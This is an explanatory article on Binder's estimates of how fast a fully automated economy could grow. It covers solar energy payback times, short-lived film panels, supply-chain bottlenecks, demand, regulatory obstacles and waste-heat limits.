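Binder's input-output method can also measure payback times, counting the energy used throughout the supply chain. With present solar technology the payback time is 1.57 years, so solar power can grow at no more than 0.64 a year, doubling every 13 months. The rest of the economy also needs energy and capital to grow, which limits growth of the whole economy to 0.48 a year, doubling about every 17 months, even with factories running around the clock and no spending on offices. Using fossil fuels, the same economy could grow at 1.15 a year, doubling about every seven months.

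The limit on solar growth is stricter in less sunny places. A gigawatt of solar capacity in China generates little more than half as much electricity as a gigawatt in the United States. If it took the same energy to build, it would need nearly three years to generate that energy, and the fastest possible doubling would take two years.

The energy needed to make solar panels has not stopped solar power from growing quickly, because manufacturers can draw on other energy sources. World solar output grew by 30% in 2025, a continuous rate of 0.26 a year. With an energy payback time of 1.57 years, growth at that rate takes energy equal to about 40% of what the existing panels produce. Chinese factories got much of that energy from coal. A small automated industry could also draw on outside energy, until it needed more than the rest of the economy could supply.

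### Solar panels that last one year

Binder points out that if an economy doubled every year, its output would grow more than a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine. The machine would be a negligible part of the economy for almost all of its useful life. He therefore designed the short-lived solar power system of plastic-film panels, iron-air batteries and aluminium lines, which takes far less energy to build because it has to last only one year.

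Machines would roll the film out across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly 1% of the weight of a glass panel. In a sunny place, each square metre would produce an average of 40 watts and take 4.1 million joules to make:

4.1 million joules ÷ 40 watts = about 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours

The rest of the system, including converters, cables and iron-air batteries, has a longer energy payback time. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it as the iron rusts. With a 1,000 km power line, the whole system has a payback time of 10.4 days. Making every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows would reduce this only to about three days.

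The factories also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because a factory makes panels for many years. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are new and have made few panels, so each panel has to repay a larger share of the factory's energy. The growth rate r, now per day, satisfies

r × (10.4 + 154r) = 1

which gives r = 0.054, a doubling in 13 days. The table also includes the time needed to process materials and build factories, but no time for transport between them.

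| System | Energy payback time | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Nobody has built such a system, and the design assumes decades of engineering progress, including large-scale production of its perovskite panels. The batteries depend on a catalyst that has to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Binder used an AI model to work out the lightest factory that could do each job. Some results are close to present practice. For example, the planned aluminium smelter would take 16 days to process as much energy as went into building it, compared with 38 days for today's industry.

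Even if the system and its factories took ten times as much energy to build as the design assumes, energy supply could still double in under three months, before allowing for delays. Shortages of iodine and caesium could slow growth before the energy needed for construction does. Matching today's energy use of about 18 TW would take 450,000 square kilometres of film, an area the size of Sweden, before accounting for storage losses.

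### Chips, castings and other weak links

Even if energy could double in weeks, the rest of the economy might not keep up. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, so their potential growth rates are much harder to calculate from first principles. A LessWrong reader suggested that advanced chip production might be the main limit. Binder, who posts there as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger industry could make up for slow production. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that a chip shortage could be hidden within a broader industry in his tables.

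The same problem applies to power equipment. When a model groups all machinery together, a factory that makes ordinary pumps counts towards the same total as a foundry for single-crystal turbine blades. Binder also leaves out the present backlogs for turbines and transformers, because a long queue does not mean a machine takes long to make. That is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded every industry in proportion, but less so for the first doubling, when buyers would have to wait for new foundries and presses, which take human builders two years or more to add. Solar panels need fewer parts from these foundries and presses than turbines or reactors do, so they would probably supply most of the early growth.

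Many economists expect weak links to slow growth for much longer. They think the tasks that AI cannot do hold back all the others. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100.

Binder replies that workers could move to the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This works only if people can learn those tasks and the tasks don't require scarce skills or equipment. But twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, so the economists' forecast is far too low if AI and robots can do nearly all physical work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon they will be able to do it.

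### Who would buy the output, and who could stop it

Most past booms in power plant construction ended when demand fell. An automated economy could avoid such a fall for a while, because its factories would sell most of their output to each other. But the factories' owners would stop investing unless they ultimately wanted something the factories could produce.

Demand could absorb a lot of growth at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. He also calculates that if people consumed half of the output, the economy would still double every 20 months, as would the supply of consumer goods.

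Beyond that point, the case for continued growth depends mainly on rivalry. If two equal economies can each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years. In an interview with Forethought, Binder discussed why such competition makes restraint unstable. He also thinks regulation in one place would move construction elsewhere, since an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable.

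Past experience gives some reason to doubt this. Most countries stopped ordering reactors within a few years of each other, even though they competed economically and militarily, and American voters rejected data centres in nearly all the local ballots held in November 2026. The profits from full automation would be much larger, so bans would be harder to maintain. But Binder's faster estimates assume that permits take no time, whereas the SunZia power line spent most of its seventeen years waiting for approvals and redesign. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, another Forethought interview, suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, perhaps because they can override such objections.

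Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is a Forethought interview with Binder. A forum user who reposted it commented that Binder's analyses show very fast growth is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because an input-output table can show how much steel a factory needs but not whether its owner will be allowed to build it.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects more generally that rich economies already struggle to sustain growth of 3% a year. This is a good reason to doubt growth that depends on new ideas. It is a weaker reason to doubt growth under full automation, because those economies could not manufacture workers.

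### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At 18 TW, that heat averages only 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, too little to affect the global climate much. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach about 1,150 TW after six years. That is 2.3 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air.

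Reactors would reach this level of heating sooner, because they release about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Solar power avoids part of the problem, since sunlight warms the ground with or without panels. But dark panels absorb light that pale ground would have reflected. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, and desert sand reflects 35% of it while panels reflect 10%, the panels absorb an extra 50 watts per square metre, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity they generate. On darker ground the extra heat would be much smaller, and people could offset some of it by making other surfaces more reflective.

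Land would run out soon afterwards. The thin panels would generate about 6,000 TW if they covered all the land on Earth, which is between eight and nine doublings from today's energy use. At one doubling every 16 days, reaching that output would take four and a half months.
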